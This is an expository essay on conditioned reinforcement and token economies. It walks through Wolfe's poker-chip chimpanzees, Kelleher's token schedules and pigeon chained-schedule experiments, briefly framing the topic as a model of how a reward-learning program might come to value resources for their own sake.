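# Conditioned reinforcement, tokens and money as a model of learned resource-seeking

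## How a stimulus can come to be valued, and how to test it

In conditioned reinforcement, a stimulus of no use in itself comes to support behaviour because of its learned relation to something useful. For example, a rat in a small chamber hears a tone, and a food pellet drops into a tray. This happens many times, whatever the rat does. Then the experimenter shuts off the food and puts a lever into the chamber for the first time. Pressing the lever only sounds the tone. The rat presses it, finds the tray empty, and presses again.

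In 1938 B. F. Skinner described rats that pressed a lever for a click that had earlier come with food, even though no food now followed. Clicker training, which Karen Pryor later popularized among dog trainers, relies on the same effect, as *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* recounts. People do something similar when they work for money, which they can't eat. A parallel question is whether a computer program that learns from reward, having learned to gather resources as a means, could come to gather them for their own sake. In all these cases the behaviour looks much the same from outside, and the hard part is finding out why the learner does it.

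### The vocabulary

*Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* defines a reinforcer as an event that changes how often a response occurs when the event depends on that response. Reinforcement is the strengthening of the response. Food is a primary reinforcer for a hungry rat because it strengthens lever pressing without prior learning. A tone that strengthens pressing only because of its history with food is a conditioned reinforcer (older texts have "secondary reinforcer"). A token is an object or mark that the learner earns, can keep, and later exchanges for something else, called the backup reinforcer. If a chimpanzee trades a poker chip for a grape, the chip is the token and the grape is its backup reinforcer.

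A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses produce the reinforcer. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the reinforcer follows a set number of responses, so with a ratio of 10, every tenth press produces it. On a fixed-interval schedule, the reinforcer follows the first response after a set time, such as 60 seconds, and earlier responses have no effect. A variable-interval schedule works the same way, except that the interval changes unpredictably around an average. Tokens require two schedules, one for earning them and one for exchanging them. If ten presses earn a token and the exchange opens after five tokens, the animal must press fifty times before it first gets food.

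### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, has separate words for what is good now and what is good because of what comes later. Reward is the number that the learner receives at a step and that its training pushes it to accumulate. Value is the total future reward that the learner can expect from a state, meaning from the situation it is in. Suppose that eating the pellet gives a reward of 10, that hearing the tone gives 0, and that the pellet follows the tone nine times in ten. Then

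value of the tone = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The tone brings no reward, yet it has nearly as much value as the food. Many algorithms also give later rewards slightly less weight than immediate ones, which would lower the 9 somewhat. A state can even have high value and negative reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which the learner can collect a large reward only by passing through an intermediate state with a reward of −1.

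Marklund and colleagues connect reward and value with the older distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. Reward expresses terminal goals, which someone pursues for their own sake. A state with high value and no reward is an instrumental goal, worth reaching only because of what it leads to. The psychologist Rigoli (2025) makes the same distinction in *On the origin of the reward function*. In Rigoli's scheme, a learner that plans ahead has a transition function, which represents beliefs about what leads to what, and a reward function, which represents beliefs about how good each outcome is in itself. An outcome is an end if the reward function assigns it a nonzero number. For example, the reward function assigns 0 to a fridge with a chocolate bar inside and 10 to the chocolate, so opening the fridge makes sense only because of the transition to the chocolate.

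Psychologists use "reward" and "value" more loosely. They often call the food itself a reward, and when they write that a cue "has value", they may mean either a stored estimate of food to come or a worth that the cue has on its own. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the experiments comes from this ambiguity about value.

### Why the rat might press

On the signpost account, the rat has learned that the tone signals how to get food. The tone guides the rat without strengthening the press. Some psychologists would extend this account to food itself. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* discusses an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which a pigeon that had earned food in one place had to move to another to earn more. The birds moved more often, whereas simple strengthening would have made them repeat the response that had just produced food. If one delivery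 of food can signal where to get the next, a tone can certainly signal where to get food.

The rat may instead have a cached value for the tone, an estimate of 9 stored during the pairings, and act on that estimate without working out what the tone leads to. (A program can learn such estimates through the temporal-difference rule, which moves the estimate for each state slightly towards the reward that follows plus the estimate for the next state.) A press that sounds the tone moves the rat from a state with a low estimate to one with a high estimate, and this increase strengthens the press much as food would. In this case the tone is itself a reinforcer, though its value derives from its earlier pairing with food.

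Alternatively, the tone may have become an end in itself, meaning that the reward function now gives it more than 0. The rat would then want tones in roughly the way it wants pellets. This is easy to confuse with a cached value, since both give the tone a positive number. But a cached value is an estimate of something else, so if the food is gone for good, the cached value of 9 is wrong and further experience should correct it. A reward of 2 for the tone itself isn't an estimate, so it doesn't become wrong when the food disappears.

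The readings are compatible. Rigoli holds that a cue that has directly preceded food is partly a means to the food and partly an incentive in its own right. A single rat could also have both a map of its surroundings and stored estimates.

### What the tests can separate

Psychologists have three main tests. They can teach a new response using the token as the only reward. They can also stop providing the backup reinforcer and track the decline in responding (extinction), or make the backup reinforcer unwanted (devaluation). The table gives the simplest form of each prediction.

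| Test | Signpost | Cached value | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| New response, token alone | Learner works while it expects the backup reinforcer | Learner works | Learner works |
| Extinction: tokens continue, backup reinforcer stops | Work stops once the learner sees that the token leads nowhere | Work fades as the estimate falls | Work continues |
| Devaluation of the backup reinforcer | Work stops at once | Work continues until experience revises the estimate | Work continues |

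In the new-response test, a rat can press an unfamiliar lever to produce a tone. The lever must be unfamiliar because, if the rat had earlier pressed it for food, its presses might simply be left over from that training. Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013), in *The amygdala*, describe the usual arrangement, in which one lever produces the tone and a control lever produces nothing. The control is necessary because rats press levers anyway, and a rat excited by the tone may press everything more.

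Experimenters can also vary the cue. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats pressed more for a cue that had come before food than for a comparison cue that had not. They pressed no more for a cue that had only predicted the food cue than for its own comparison cue. A simple signpost account has difficulty explaining this result, because such a cue also signals food indirectly, though rats may not make the two-step inference in this situation.

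*The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control* scored each rat by adding its pokes into a port that briefly presented the cue to its contacts with the cue, then subtracting its pokes into an inactive port. A rat can score high on this index because the cue attracts it, even if it did little work to make the cue appear.

Even a clean result doesn't show why the rat presses. Rigoli objects that the tone may still be neutral in itself, only a step towards food. A rat that treats the tone this way will also press, because it expects the pellet that used to follow and hasn't yet learned that the pellets have stopped.

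**Extinction.** Suppose that each tone without food reduces the cached value by a tenth. The value falls from 9 to 8.1 after one tone, to about 4.3 after seven and to about 1.1 after twenty, and the pressing should fade with it. A rat that plans might stop earlier or later than this, because it has to notice that the rule has changed, and a run of tones without food is weak evidence of a change if food only ever followed some of the tones. The speed of the decline therefore does little to show which account is right.

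Work that continued indefinitely would be stronger evidence, at least with tones. Results with tokens are harder to interpret because the learner can keep them. A chimpanzee that goes on earning chips after the exchange has closed may be saving them for when it reopens, which is reasonable instrumental behaviour if it has reopened before.

A decline in pressing does not rule out that the animal values the tone as an end, either. If pairings with food made the tone an end, presenting it without food might undo that. The decline may also be less complete than it looks. Fernando and colleagues stress that extinction does not erase the original learning. The animal forms a second memory, that the tone now comes without food, and this memory suppresses the older one in the place where the new one formed, so pressing can stop in one chamber while whatever drove it survives.

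In **devaluation**, the experimenter makes the food less desirable without changing the relation between tone and food. The experimenter can let the rat eat the food and then make it ill with an injection of lithium chloride, or let it eat its fill. The tone is not played during this stage, so the rat cannot learn directly that the tone now leads to something it does not want. The rat is then given a lever that produces only the tone. If the pellet's reward has dropped to 0, a rat that works out the tone's value gets 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press, while a rat that looks up a stored value still gets 9.

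Rats have kept pressing for the signal of a spoiled food. Many researchers therefore take the new-response test as a measure of the cue's own value, apart from any expectation of food, and *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* presents this as the generally accepted view. Rigoli goes further and concludes that the cue has become valuable in itself rather than merely as a means. That does not follow, because a rat that looks up a stored value of 9 also keeps pressing, and its 9 is only an old estimate of food. Pressing that survives devaluation counts against the signpost account, but it doesn't show whether the cue has a cached value or has become an end.

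Continued pressing for the tone counts even against the signpost account only if the devaluation worked. Devaluing a food by satiety is risky. Rigoli describes rats that had only ever eaten a food when hungry; once full, they pressed for it as much as hungry rats did, until they had eaten it while full and found it not worth having. The tone may also be linked with something good in general, which Fernando and colleagues distinguish from a link with a specific outcome. A rat with only the general link has little reason to stop when one food is devalued, just as a worker who no longer likes bread still wants wages. The pressing may also be a habit. After long training, a familiar situation can set off a response whatever the response brings, so an old lever press may outlast devaluation even if the tone is worth nothing to the rat. This is a good reason to combine devaluation with a newly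 taught response, which has had no time to become a habit.

To tell whether a token has only a cached value or has become an end, the experimenter has to give the learner enough time to find out that the token no longer leads to anything it wants. A cached value is a stored estimate, so it has to fall if the learner keeps updating it. If the learner kept working for the token after any plausible updating would have finished, that would be strong evidence that the token is an end. If the learner gradually stops working, a cached value is the simpler explanation, although the lever presses would look the same if the token had become an end through learning and then stopped being one through further learning.

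## Chimpanzees that worked for poker chips

In the 1930s the psychologist John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees to buy grapes with poker chips. He worked at the Yale Laboratories of Primate Biology, later the Yerkes Primate Center, and published the results in 1936. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947) retold them for the public. Most of the stories about individual animals come from that article. Its observations are more useful than its explanations, because it describes the chimpanzees as thrifty savers, idle rich and tyrannical husbands.

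### Learning what a chip buys

The vending machine had a slot for chips and a food cup, and each white chip inserted released one grape. Some of the animals learned this very quickly. Moos, a six-year-old male, watched the experimenter insert a single chip, then picked another off the floor, pushed it in with a little fumbling, and waited with a hand in the cup. Before this training, the chimpanzees were less interested in the chips than in toys, so their later eagerness for chips can't have come from an existing liking for the objects themselves.

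Wolfe also had brass slugs, which fitted the slot but produced no food. When the animals first found chips and slugs mixed on the floor, they grabbed both. Within a few days every one of them could tell the two apart. Three females who shared a cage, Alpha, Bula and Bimba, scrambled for the white chips and stole them from one another, but left the slugs alone. De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange*, describe the change as extinction, meaning that the chimpanzees stopped putting slugs into the machine because no food followed.

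The preference for white chips over brass slugs rules out the explanation that the chimpanzees simply enjoyed picking things up and putting them through a slot. It doesn't help much in choosing between other explanations, because a chimpanzee would prefer white chips whether it treated them as a sign of where to get grapes, as things with a stored value, or as worth having in themselves. The slugs had never bought anything, so the comparison also couldn't test whether a token keeps its value after it stops buying things.

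In 1937, following Wolfe's example, Carpenter and Locke tested a capuchin monkey, called Trader in Natural History, who was less particular about which chips he traded. He kept handing over green chips, which bought bread he wouldn't eat, and sometimes yellow chips, which bought nothing. He usually did this just after eating a lot of his favourite food. The magazine says Trader liked making a deal for its own sake. Perhaps he did, but a monkey with a full stomach also loses nothing by offering the wrong chip. Under either explanation, his willingness to give the chips away suggests that he didn't value them for themselves.

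### Working for chips and for food

Until then the chimpanzees had received their chips free. To find out whether they would work for chips, Wolfe built a second machine with a weighted handle. At first each lift of the handle gave access to one grape. Once the animals had learned this, Wolfe loaded the machine with white chips instead and later let them buy a grape with each chip.

According to Natural History, the chimpanzees worked as readily for chips as for grapes and lifted very heavy weights to get them. But De Petrillo and colleagues report that, of four chimpanzees compared on the weight-lifting machine, three did about equally well for chips and for food, and the fourth did better for food. With only four animals, the safe conclusion is that chips can be nearly as effective a reward as food for at least some chimpanzees.

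The comparison also favors chips, because an animal working for grapes has to stop and eat them and gradually fills up, while one working for chips does neither. Chips could therefore match grapes in the number of lifts even if each chip were somewhat less attractive than a grape.

The chimpanzees had first lifted the handle for grapes, so their lifting for chips might have been left over from that stage of training. But when Wolfe loaded the machine with brass slugs, the animals did no work. A leftover habit would have kept them lifting for a while whatever the machine contained, so the white chips must have contributed something.

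It is harder to say what the chips themselves contributed, because they could be exchanged for food throughout these tests. A chimpanzee that cared only about grapes and fully understood both machines would also have lifted the handle for white chips and ignored the brass ones, as Wolfe's animals did.

### Delay, and the effect of chips already in hand

In the next tests the chimpanzees had to wait before spending their chips, and they responded to the delay very differently. Velt worked energetically as long as he could run to the vending machine with each chip, but stopped working when he had to keep his chips for an hour. Moos and Bimba worked even when they couldn't spend the chips until the next day.

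In reinforcement learning terms, one could describe these animals as discounting future food at different rates. Suppose a grape is worth 10 and one animal halves that value for each hour it has to wait. A chip earned an hour before the exchange is then worth 5 to that animal, which may be too little to justify lifting a heavy handle. An animal that discounts by only a tenth per hour would still value the chip at 9.

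But Moos's patience depended on the kind of delay. He had put up with waiting overnight, but when Wolfe set the vending machine to deliver the grape several minutes after the chip went in, Moos seized the machine and shook it. The obvious difference is that overnight he still had the chip. Once he had put it in the slot, he had neither chip nor grape, and a machine that had always delivered at once now seemed to be broken. Holding a chip may help an animal wait partly because it gives the animal something to see and touch between the work and the food. Chips could then help keep an animal working without being desirable in themselves.

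Wolfe then let Moos and Bimba work for chips as much as they liked in ten-minute periods. In one period Moos lifted an eighteen-pound handle until he had 185 chips, brushing each one to the floor without stopping to grasp it. Both animals worked fastest at the beginning and slowed from minute to minute. Wolfe suspected that they slowed because the growing pile of chips made further chips less attractive, not because they were tired. To check, he gave Moos 30 chips before the work began, and Moos lifted the handle 13 times. With no chips at the start, Moos almost always lifted it at least 100 times. Wolfe repeated the comparison several times with the same outcome.

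The direction of the result supports Wolfe's explanation, but the numbers don't quite fit. On the days when Moos started with no chips, he must have passed 30 on the way to 100, and then earned at least another 70. If only the size of the pile mattered, 30 free chips should have put him in the same position, with more time left. Instead he stopped at 43. The free chips may have suggested to him that more might come without work. Or having none may have got him started, and he then kept going. Wolfe's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and it comes from a single animal.

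### Chips for different goods

Wolfe next introduced more colours. A white chip still bought one grape, a blue chip now bought two, and a red chip bought a drink of water. A yellow chip went into a slot beside the door of the experimental room and bought a ride on the experimenter's shoulders back to the home cage.

After some practice, the chimpanzees chose blue chips over white ones. Thirsty animals chose red chips over both. Hackenberg (2018), in *Token reinforcement*, uses Wolfe's tests with hungry and thirsty animals to illustrate that a token's value can depend on the animal's current needs. This is evidence against the simplest version of a cached value, in which each colour has one stored number. If blue had a stored value of 20 and red had 10, the animal would take blue whether it was thirsty or not.

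However, a more elaborate form of cached value could also explain this behaviour. The animal might have stored one set of values for when it was hungry and another for when it was thirsty, if it had already spent red chips while thirsty. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to teach animals what each colour bought before they had ever been thirsty in the experiment, then make them thirsty for the first time and let them choose between the chips. An animal that took red at once would have to be working out what the chip would bring.

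Two stories about Bula come closer to such a test. Early in the experiments, she heard her closest companion, a smaller chimpanzee, crying in the living quarters. Bula dropped her task and strained at the door handle. Weeks later, after she had learned what yellow chips were for, she heard the same cries. She left the door alone, found a yellow chip, put it in the slot and ran to the experimenter with her arms out. Another time, she was buying grapes with blue chips when the experimenter opened a box and put a white rat on the floor beside her. She edged round the rat, seized a yellow chip and used it to leave.

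If Bula had never before used a yellow chip to reach a crying friend or escape from a rat, then she was combining what she knew about the chip with a new need and planning to use the chip as a means of meeting it. But Natural History doesn't report how often she had already used yellow chips, or in what circumstances, and a general habit of paying to leave whenever she was upset would look much the same. A few of the other chimpanzees never used the yellow chips. They seemed content to stay in the experimental room, so the ride home and the chip that bought it were presumably worth nothing to them.

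### Keeping, begging and taking

When the chimpanzees Bula and Bimba shared a cage and received a large supply of poker chips, Bula took nearly all of them. Bimba whined and held out an empty hand, and Bula dropped one chip into it. When the vending machine arrived, Bula shouldered Bimba aside, bought slice after slice of orange, and gave her the peels.

When Velt lived with Bimba, he wouldn't let her touch a chip until he had chosen the ones he wanted. At the machine he spent his own chips and then stared at her until she dropped hers, which he picked up and spent too. But Moos took each chip that Velt picked up, and after losing a few this way, Velt stopped collecting them while Moos was there.

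These are anecdotes about a few animals, but later observers have seen similar behaviour. In *Token transfer between mother and offspring chimpanzees*, Tanaka and Yamamoto (2009) found that mothers sometimes shared tokens with their young or let the young take tokens from their hands. In one pair, the daughter sometimes gave her mother tokens when the mother begged. Most transfers followed begging, and Tanaka and Yamamoto conclude that chimpanzees compete for tokens as they do for food.

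The chimpanzees guarded their poker chips only until the machine came. Bula spent her hoard on oranges, Velt spent his chips and then Bimba's, and Moos and Bimba, after keeping their chips overnight, wanted to exchange them promptly the next day. No animal in these stories kept its chips when it could have bought food. If the chips had become an end in themselves, we would expect at least some reluctance to part with them. The competition shows that the chimpanzees wanted the chips badly, but that could come from wanting grapes badly rather than from greed for money.

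### Symbols or conditioning

Some writers of the time went further and concluded that the chip was a symbol of food and that the animals had shown a rudimentary form of the ability behind human language. *Natural History* takes this view, but Skinner did not share it. In a passage from *Cumulative Record* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he recalls training a rat to do something similar in order to show that operant conditioning, the strengthening of behaviour by its consequences, could explain the chimpanzees' performance.

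The rat's behavior shows that an animal can earn an object and trade it for food without a special ability to use symbols. But the chimpanzees may have learned differently from the rat. Moos seems to have understood the vending machine after one demonstration, and Bula may have put a yellow chip to a new use. Calling the chips symbols does little to show which of the three accounts is right, since a chip could stand for a grape on any of them.

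### Teaching with chips

The chimpanzees had already learned the simple task of lifting a handle for food. In 1937, J. T. Cowles tested whether chimpanzees could learn something new with chips as the reward. Cowles used discrimination tasks, in which the animal has to learn which choice earns the reward. De Petrillo and colleagues report that two chimpanzees learned such a task rapidly with both food and tokens, and that one did better overall with food. They also cite a more recent study by Sousa and Matsuzawa, in which chimpanzees learned a new matching-to-sample task (the animal sees an item and picks its match from several) when tokens were the only reward for a correct choice.

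So a token can support new learning as well as maintain an old habit. The chip may have reinforced the correct choice, but because it came after every correct choice and never after a wrong one, the animal could also use it to learn which choice was correct. An animal that wanted grapes and knew that chips bought them could use this information without the chip itself strengthening the choice. Learning from chips alone would be stronger evidence of reinforcement by the chip if the chips had stopped buying food before the new task began, but in Cowles's work, as in Wolfe's, they still led to food.

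The small disadvantage of tokens is easier to interpret. Food worked better than tokens for one of Cowles's two animals and one of Wolfe's four. If a chip's value comes from the food it buys, it should be worth slightly less than the food, because exchanging it takes time and effort. These results can be explained without assuming that chips have any further value.

### Saving up for the exchange

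Wolfe's chimpanzees could usually buy a grape with a single chip. In the 1950s Kelleher made the route to food longer and controlled each part of it. One schedule governs earning tokens and another governs getting access to the exchange. Allen and Kupfer, in *Token Reinforcement*, add a third, which sets the price of the goods. In Wolfe's setup, the weight-lifting machine paid one chip per lift, the experimenter decided when the animal could get to the vending machine, and the vending machine charged one chip per grape.

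Kelleher (1958), in *Fixed-ratio schedules of conditioned reinforcement with chimpanzees*, summarizes the first of these studies, which used fixed-interval schedules and schedules with both fixed-interval and fixed-ratio parts. Behaviour maintained by chips resembled behaviour maintained by food in several ways. The one consistent difference was that the animals tended to respond faster as the time of exchange approached.

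Kelleher then used fixed-ratio schedules alone. According to Hackenberg, he varied the number of responses needed to earn a chip but kept the number of chips needed for an exchange the same.

A worked example shows why the animals might speed up as the exchange comes nearer. Suppose the exchange opens at ten chips and brings food worth 100, and the animal discounts this by a fifth for each chip it still has to earn. With no chips, its situation is worth 100 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7. The first chip raises this to 13.4, a gain of 2.7. The tenth chip raises it from 80 to 100, a gain of 20. If each chip strengthens responding according to how much it improves the animal's prospects, the last chips will strengthen it far more than the first, and the animal will speed up.

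So the faster work near the exchange fits both a cached value and the signpost account, since a larger pile of chips is a sign that food is nearer. It fits less well with the idea that the chimpanzees wanted chips for their own sake. If they did, they would gain as much from the first chip as from the tenth, and should work at a steady pace, or slow down as the pile grew, as Moos did.

Kelleher's chimpanzees normally paused for a long time before they began to work, but these pauses largely disappeared when he gave them free chips at the start of a session. Wolfe's gift of 30 chips had had the opposite effect on Moos. The exchange rules may explain the difference. Moos could trade each chip for one grape, so 30 chips were a supply of food and he had less need to work. Kelleher's animals had to collect a certain number before they could exchange any, and in their experience a large pile had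 always come shortly before food. Hackenberg makes a related distinction between tokens that correlate with the amount of food to come and tokens that correlate only with how close the exchange is.

The free chips are the clearest evidence in this work that tokens act as signals. The animals hadn't pressed for them, so the chips can't have reinforced any pressing, yet the animals started work sooner. The chips they earned later may still have had a reinforcing effect. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can leave the signals unchanged by delivering tokens at the same times as before, but regardless of what the animal does. Pigeons in this arrangement respond less but don't stop, so tokens seem to have both effects, at least for pigeons.

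### A signal that the animal could not keep

In 1965 Findley and Brady used a simpler stimulus, a light. A chimpanzee had to press a button thousands of times for food, and the light came on briefly at regular points along the way. The same light normally accompanied food, but no food came with these flashes. The chimpanzee paused less and got through the work more easily with the light than without it.

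Unlike a poker chip, the light couldn't be saved, stolen or spent, so its effect can't have depended on possession or on anything like the accumulation of wealth. But two possible explanations for that effect are hard to separate. The light had accompanied food in the past, which could have made it a reinforcer, and each flash also showed that another portion of the work was done. According to one theory, delay reduction, these explanations are compatible, because a signal becomes worth working for to the extent that it marks a shorter wait for food.

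## What makes a signal worth working for: pigeons on chained schedules

Findley and Brady's chimpanzee couldn't keep its light, and the pigeons used in most later research on such signals had even less chance to hoard anything. In a typical experiment, a hungry pigeon pecks a small plastic key on the chamber wall. The key can light up in different colours, and a hopper sometimes raises grain within reach. This lets the experimenter vary one property of a colour at a time and see whether the bird still pecks to turn it on.

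On a chained schedule, a pigeon has to meet several requirements, called links, in sequence. The key it pecks is a different colour in each link, and only the last link ends in food. For example, the key starts white. The first peck after 60 seconds turns it green, the first peck after another 60 seconds turns it red, and the first peck after 60 more brings grain. The usual control is a tandem schedule, which has the same three requirements but keeps the key one colour throughout. Since the work and the minimum wait are the same, any difference in pecking must come from the colours.

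Catania, Yohalem and Silverman (1980), in *Contingency and Stimulus Change in Chained Schedules of Reinforcement*, tested whether the colours simply excite the bird, whatever its pecks accomplish. They compared a three-link chain with a schedule in which pecks had no effect until the last of three periods. The pigeons pecked faster in the middle link of the chain, where pecking brought on the next colour, than in the matching period of the other schedule. The difference disappeared when a single colour replaced the three in both schedules, so the requirement to peck can't explain the faster pecking by itself. The colour nearest to food seems to have reinforced the pecks that turned it on.

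### Signals far from food

In longer chains, signals can have the opposite effect. In his 1958 doctoral thesis, Lewis Gollub gave pigeons chains of up to five fixed-interval links. In the early links of the long chains, the birds paused for long stretches and sometimes hardly pecked at all. They kept pecking on equivalent tandem schedules, which lacked the distinct colours. The pauses also delayed their food, because a fixed-interval link can't end until the bird pecks.

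The likely reason is that the first colour in a five-link chain appears only when food is furthest away. On the tandem schedule, the bird sees the same colour at the start as when it eats, and can't easily tell how far along it is. Kelleher, whose chimpanzees also paused before a long run of work, tested this idea in pigeons with Fry in 1962. They shuffled the order of the colours in a three-link chain, so that every colour sometimes came just before food, and the birds pecked more steadily than they did with a fixed order.

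Gollub's result shows a limit to how far value can spread backwards from food. The second colour in his chains brought the bird one step closer to grain, but evidently this wasn't enough to keep it pecking through the first. Rigoli argues from other experiments that a signal's value can depend less on the food when another signal comes between them. This fits Gollub's result only if the part of the value that doesn't depend on the food is small.

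The collapse in responding in the early links fits both a cached value and the signpost account better than it fits the idea that the signals had become ends in themselves. The same is true of the faster work of Kelleher's chimpanzees near the exchange.

### Choosing between two signals

Pecking rates are an awkward measure of what a signal is worth because the schedule also affects them. On a fixed interval, for instance, a bird gains nothing by pecking early. Experimenters therefore often let the bird choose between two chains, called concurrent chains. Both keys start white, and each has its own variable-interval schedule. A peck on the left key occasionally turns it red, and food follows 10 seconds later. A peck on the right key occasionally turns it green, and food follows 20 seconds later. When one key changes color, the other goes dark, and both turn white again after the food. Experimenters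 measure the share of pecks that go to the left key while both are white, when a peck can produce only a signal.

Herrnstein, who introduced this method in 1964, found that pigeons divided their pecks roughly in proportion to the rate of food during each signal. Food after 10 seconds comes at twice the rate of food after 20, so the left key should get two thirds of the pecks (0.67). But this rule leaves out how long the bird has to peck at the white keys before any signal appears. Whether a bus journey takes 10 minutes or 20 might matter a lot to someone who has waited one minute for the bus, but it will hardly matter to someone who has waited an hour.

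In 1969 Edmund Fantino proposed a rule that takes the earlier wait into account. On delay-reduction theory, a signal reinforces pecking to the extent that it marks a drop in the expected time to food. Let T be the average time to food measured from the moment both keys turn white, and let tL and tR be the times to food once the left or the right signal is on. The left signal then cuts the expected wait by T − tL and the right signal by T − tR. If the bird divides its pecks in proportion to these reductions,

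share for the left key = (T − tL) / ((T − tL) + (T − tR)).

Suppose both first links are variable-interval schedules of 60 seconds. With both running at once, a signal becomes available about every 30 seconds. The signal is red half the time and green half the time, so the wait after it appears averages 15 seconds, and T is 45. Red cuts the wait from 45 seconds to 10, a reduction of 35, and green cuts it to 20, a reduction of 25. The predicted share for the left key is 35/60, or 0.58.

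If the first links last only 20 seconds each, a signal arrives about every 10 seconds and T falls to 25. Red now saves the bird 15 seconds and green saves only 5, so the share for the left key rises to 15/20, or 0.75. Only the wait before the signals has changed, so Herrnstein's rule would give 0.67 in both cases.

When the first links are equal, the rule also simplifies. If F is the average time spent on the white keys, it becomes

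share for the left key = 0.5 + (tR − tL) / 4F.

So preference should depend on the difference between the two delays, not their ratio. Signals of 40 and 50 seconds should produce the same 0.58 as signals of 10 and 20 seconds, as long as F stays at 30. A rule based on ratios would predict a fall from 0.67 to 0.56. Savastano and Fantino tested this kind of prediction in 1996 and reported the result in their title, *Differences in delay, not ratios, control choice in concurrent chains*.

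Fantino's original experiment had already varied the first links. The signals lasted 30 and 90 seconds on average, so Herrnstein's rule predicts that 0.75 of choices will go to the 30-second signal, regardless of the first links. With first links of 600 seconds, T is 360 and Fantino's rule predicts 0.55. With first links of 120 seconds, T is 120 and the prediction is 0.75. With first links of 40 seconds, T is 80, so the 90-second signal means that food is further away than average, and the rule predicts that the bird will always choose the other key. The pigeons came close to exclusive preference with the shortest first links and close to indifference with the longest.

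If two keys lead to identical signals but one leads there more often, this form of the rule gives 0.5, meaning no preference, but pigeons prefer the key that delivers food more often. In 1971 Squires and Fantino corrected this by multiplying each key's reduction by its rate of food. The revised theory has a term for how often food comes but none for how often the signals come, which later became a point of dispute.

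Delay reduction has much in common with temporal-difference learning, in which a signal strengthens the act before it by the jump in estimated value.

### Preferring the key that pays less

Pigeons will give up food for an informative signal. *When good news leads to bad choices* (McDevitt, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which one key always led to food after a delay and another led to food only half the time. The birds chose the poorer key much more often when a colour during the delay showed whether food was coming.

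The length of the first link can reverse this preference. In *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (2024), pigeons chose between two keys. One gave food half the time, with colours that did not signal whether food was coming. The other gave food only a fifth of the time, with one colour for food and another for no food. The delay after a choice was always 8 seconds. The birds strongly preferred the key that gave food less often when the first link was short, but strongly preferred the other key when it was long. In one experiment the first link initially averaged 4.75 seconds, and the experimenters then shortened it to 1.7 seconds for some birds and lengthened it to 35 seconds for others.

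This makes sense in terms of delay reduction. A bird that has been pecking for only two seconds gains little from a colour that is followed by food half the time, but a lot from one that is always followed by food. After a long first link, reaching any colour is an improvement, and the chance of food matters more.

This result is harder to explain with a simple signpost account. The food came after a fixed time whatever the bird did, so the bird couldn't use the colour to get more of it. A pigeon that cared only about the chance of food would always have chosen the key more likely to lead to it, so the colour that signalled food must have contributed something to the choice.

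### Pecking for news

Observing responses are a more direct way to study this. An observing response turns on a signal that shows which schedule is in force, but the response has no effect on food delivery. Wyckoff developed the method with pigeons in the 1950s. Periods with food alternate with periods without, and the key normally looks the same in both. If the bird makes the observing response, the key changes to one colour in periods with food and another in periods without. Pigeons readily learn to make the response.

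One explanation is that animals like to reduce their uncertainty. The other, which *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* calls the conditioned reinforcement hypothesis, is that the colour that signals food has become a reinforcer through its pairing with food. If animals want information, they should also work for a colour that means "no food", because it is just as informative. Under the conditioned reinforcement hypothesis, pairing with the absence of food should instead make that colour unattractive. This poses a difficulty for the hypothesis, because the effects of the two colours could cancel out.

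In *Revisiting the role of bad news in maintaining human observing behavior*, Fantino and Silberberg (2010) found that people clearly preferred good news or no news to bad news. Participants chose bad news over no news in one experiment, but there the absence of bad news reliably meant that the news was good. When the researchers weakened that connection, the results fell in between. Fantino and Silberberg conclude that information is reinforcing only when it is positive or useful. Rigoli cites an experiment by Bland and colleagues in which pigeons preferred a key that led to a food-related colour over a key that led to the same colour plus a colour that had signalled no food. So pigeons seem to avoid bad news too, although this doesn't explain why its unpleasantness fails to cancel the appeal of good news.

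The case for conditioned reinforcement would also be stronger if birds treated the number of signals as they treat the number of food deliveries. In most choice experiments, more signals also mean more food. Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, separated the two. Pecks on a centre key produced food on a 90-second variable interval during some periods and nothing during others. During the food periods, pecks on either of two side keys could turn on a good-news colour for 15 seconds. Across conditions, the researchers changed how often each side key turned on the colour but kept the rate of food the same.

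The birds' choices followed the generalized matching law, the standard equation for choices between sources of food:

log(B1/B2) = a × log(S1/S2) + log b.

B1 and B2 are the pecks on the two side keys, and S1 and S2 are the numbers of signals those pecks produce. The exponent a measures how sensitive the bird is to the difference between S1 and S2, and b measures any fixed preference for one key. If a and b are both 1, a key that turns on the colour three times as often as the other gets three times as many pecks. Shahan and colleagues point out that delay-reduction theory has no term that could produce this result, since the rate of food never changed.

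The experiment is good evidence that the signals influence choice in the way food does, but weaker evidence that they are valuable apart from their use. A pigeon that knew when the centre key was worth pecking could avoid pecking in the empty periods, so the key that showed this more often was more useful.

### Signals as signposts

Suppose a pigeon can peck two keys, and pecks on either key sometimes produce food and sometimes only a brief light. In this part of the session, the left key gives four times as much food as the right, but the right key gives four times as many lights. After a peck on the right key produces a light, the bird should peck right again if the light strengthens the peck that produced it, but should go left if it has learned that lights come mainly from the key with less food.

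Davison and Baum arranged situations like this in *Do conditional reinforcers count?* (2006). The share of food from each key changed several times in a session without warning, and the lights came more often either from the key that gave more food or from the key that gave less. After a light, the birds moved toward the key where food was more likely, even if that meant leaving the key that had just produced the light.

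Davison and Baum (2010), in *Stimulus effects on local preference*, then varied whether the bird's own pecks turned the stimulus on and off and whether the stimulus was paired with food. Choices changed less after the stimulus than after food. The direction of the change depended entirely on how the way stimuli were divided between the keys correlated with the way food was divided. It didn't matter whether the stimulus had been paired with food, although on the usual account this pairing creates a conditioned reinforcer.

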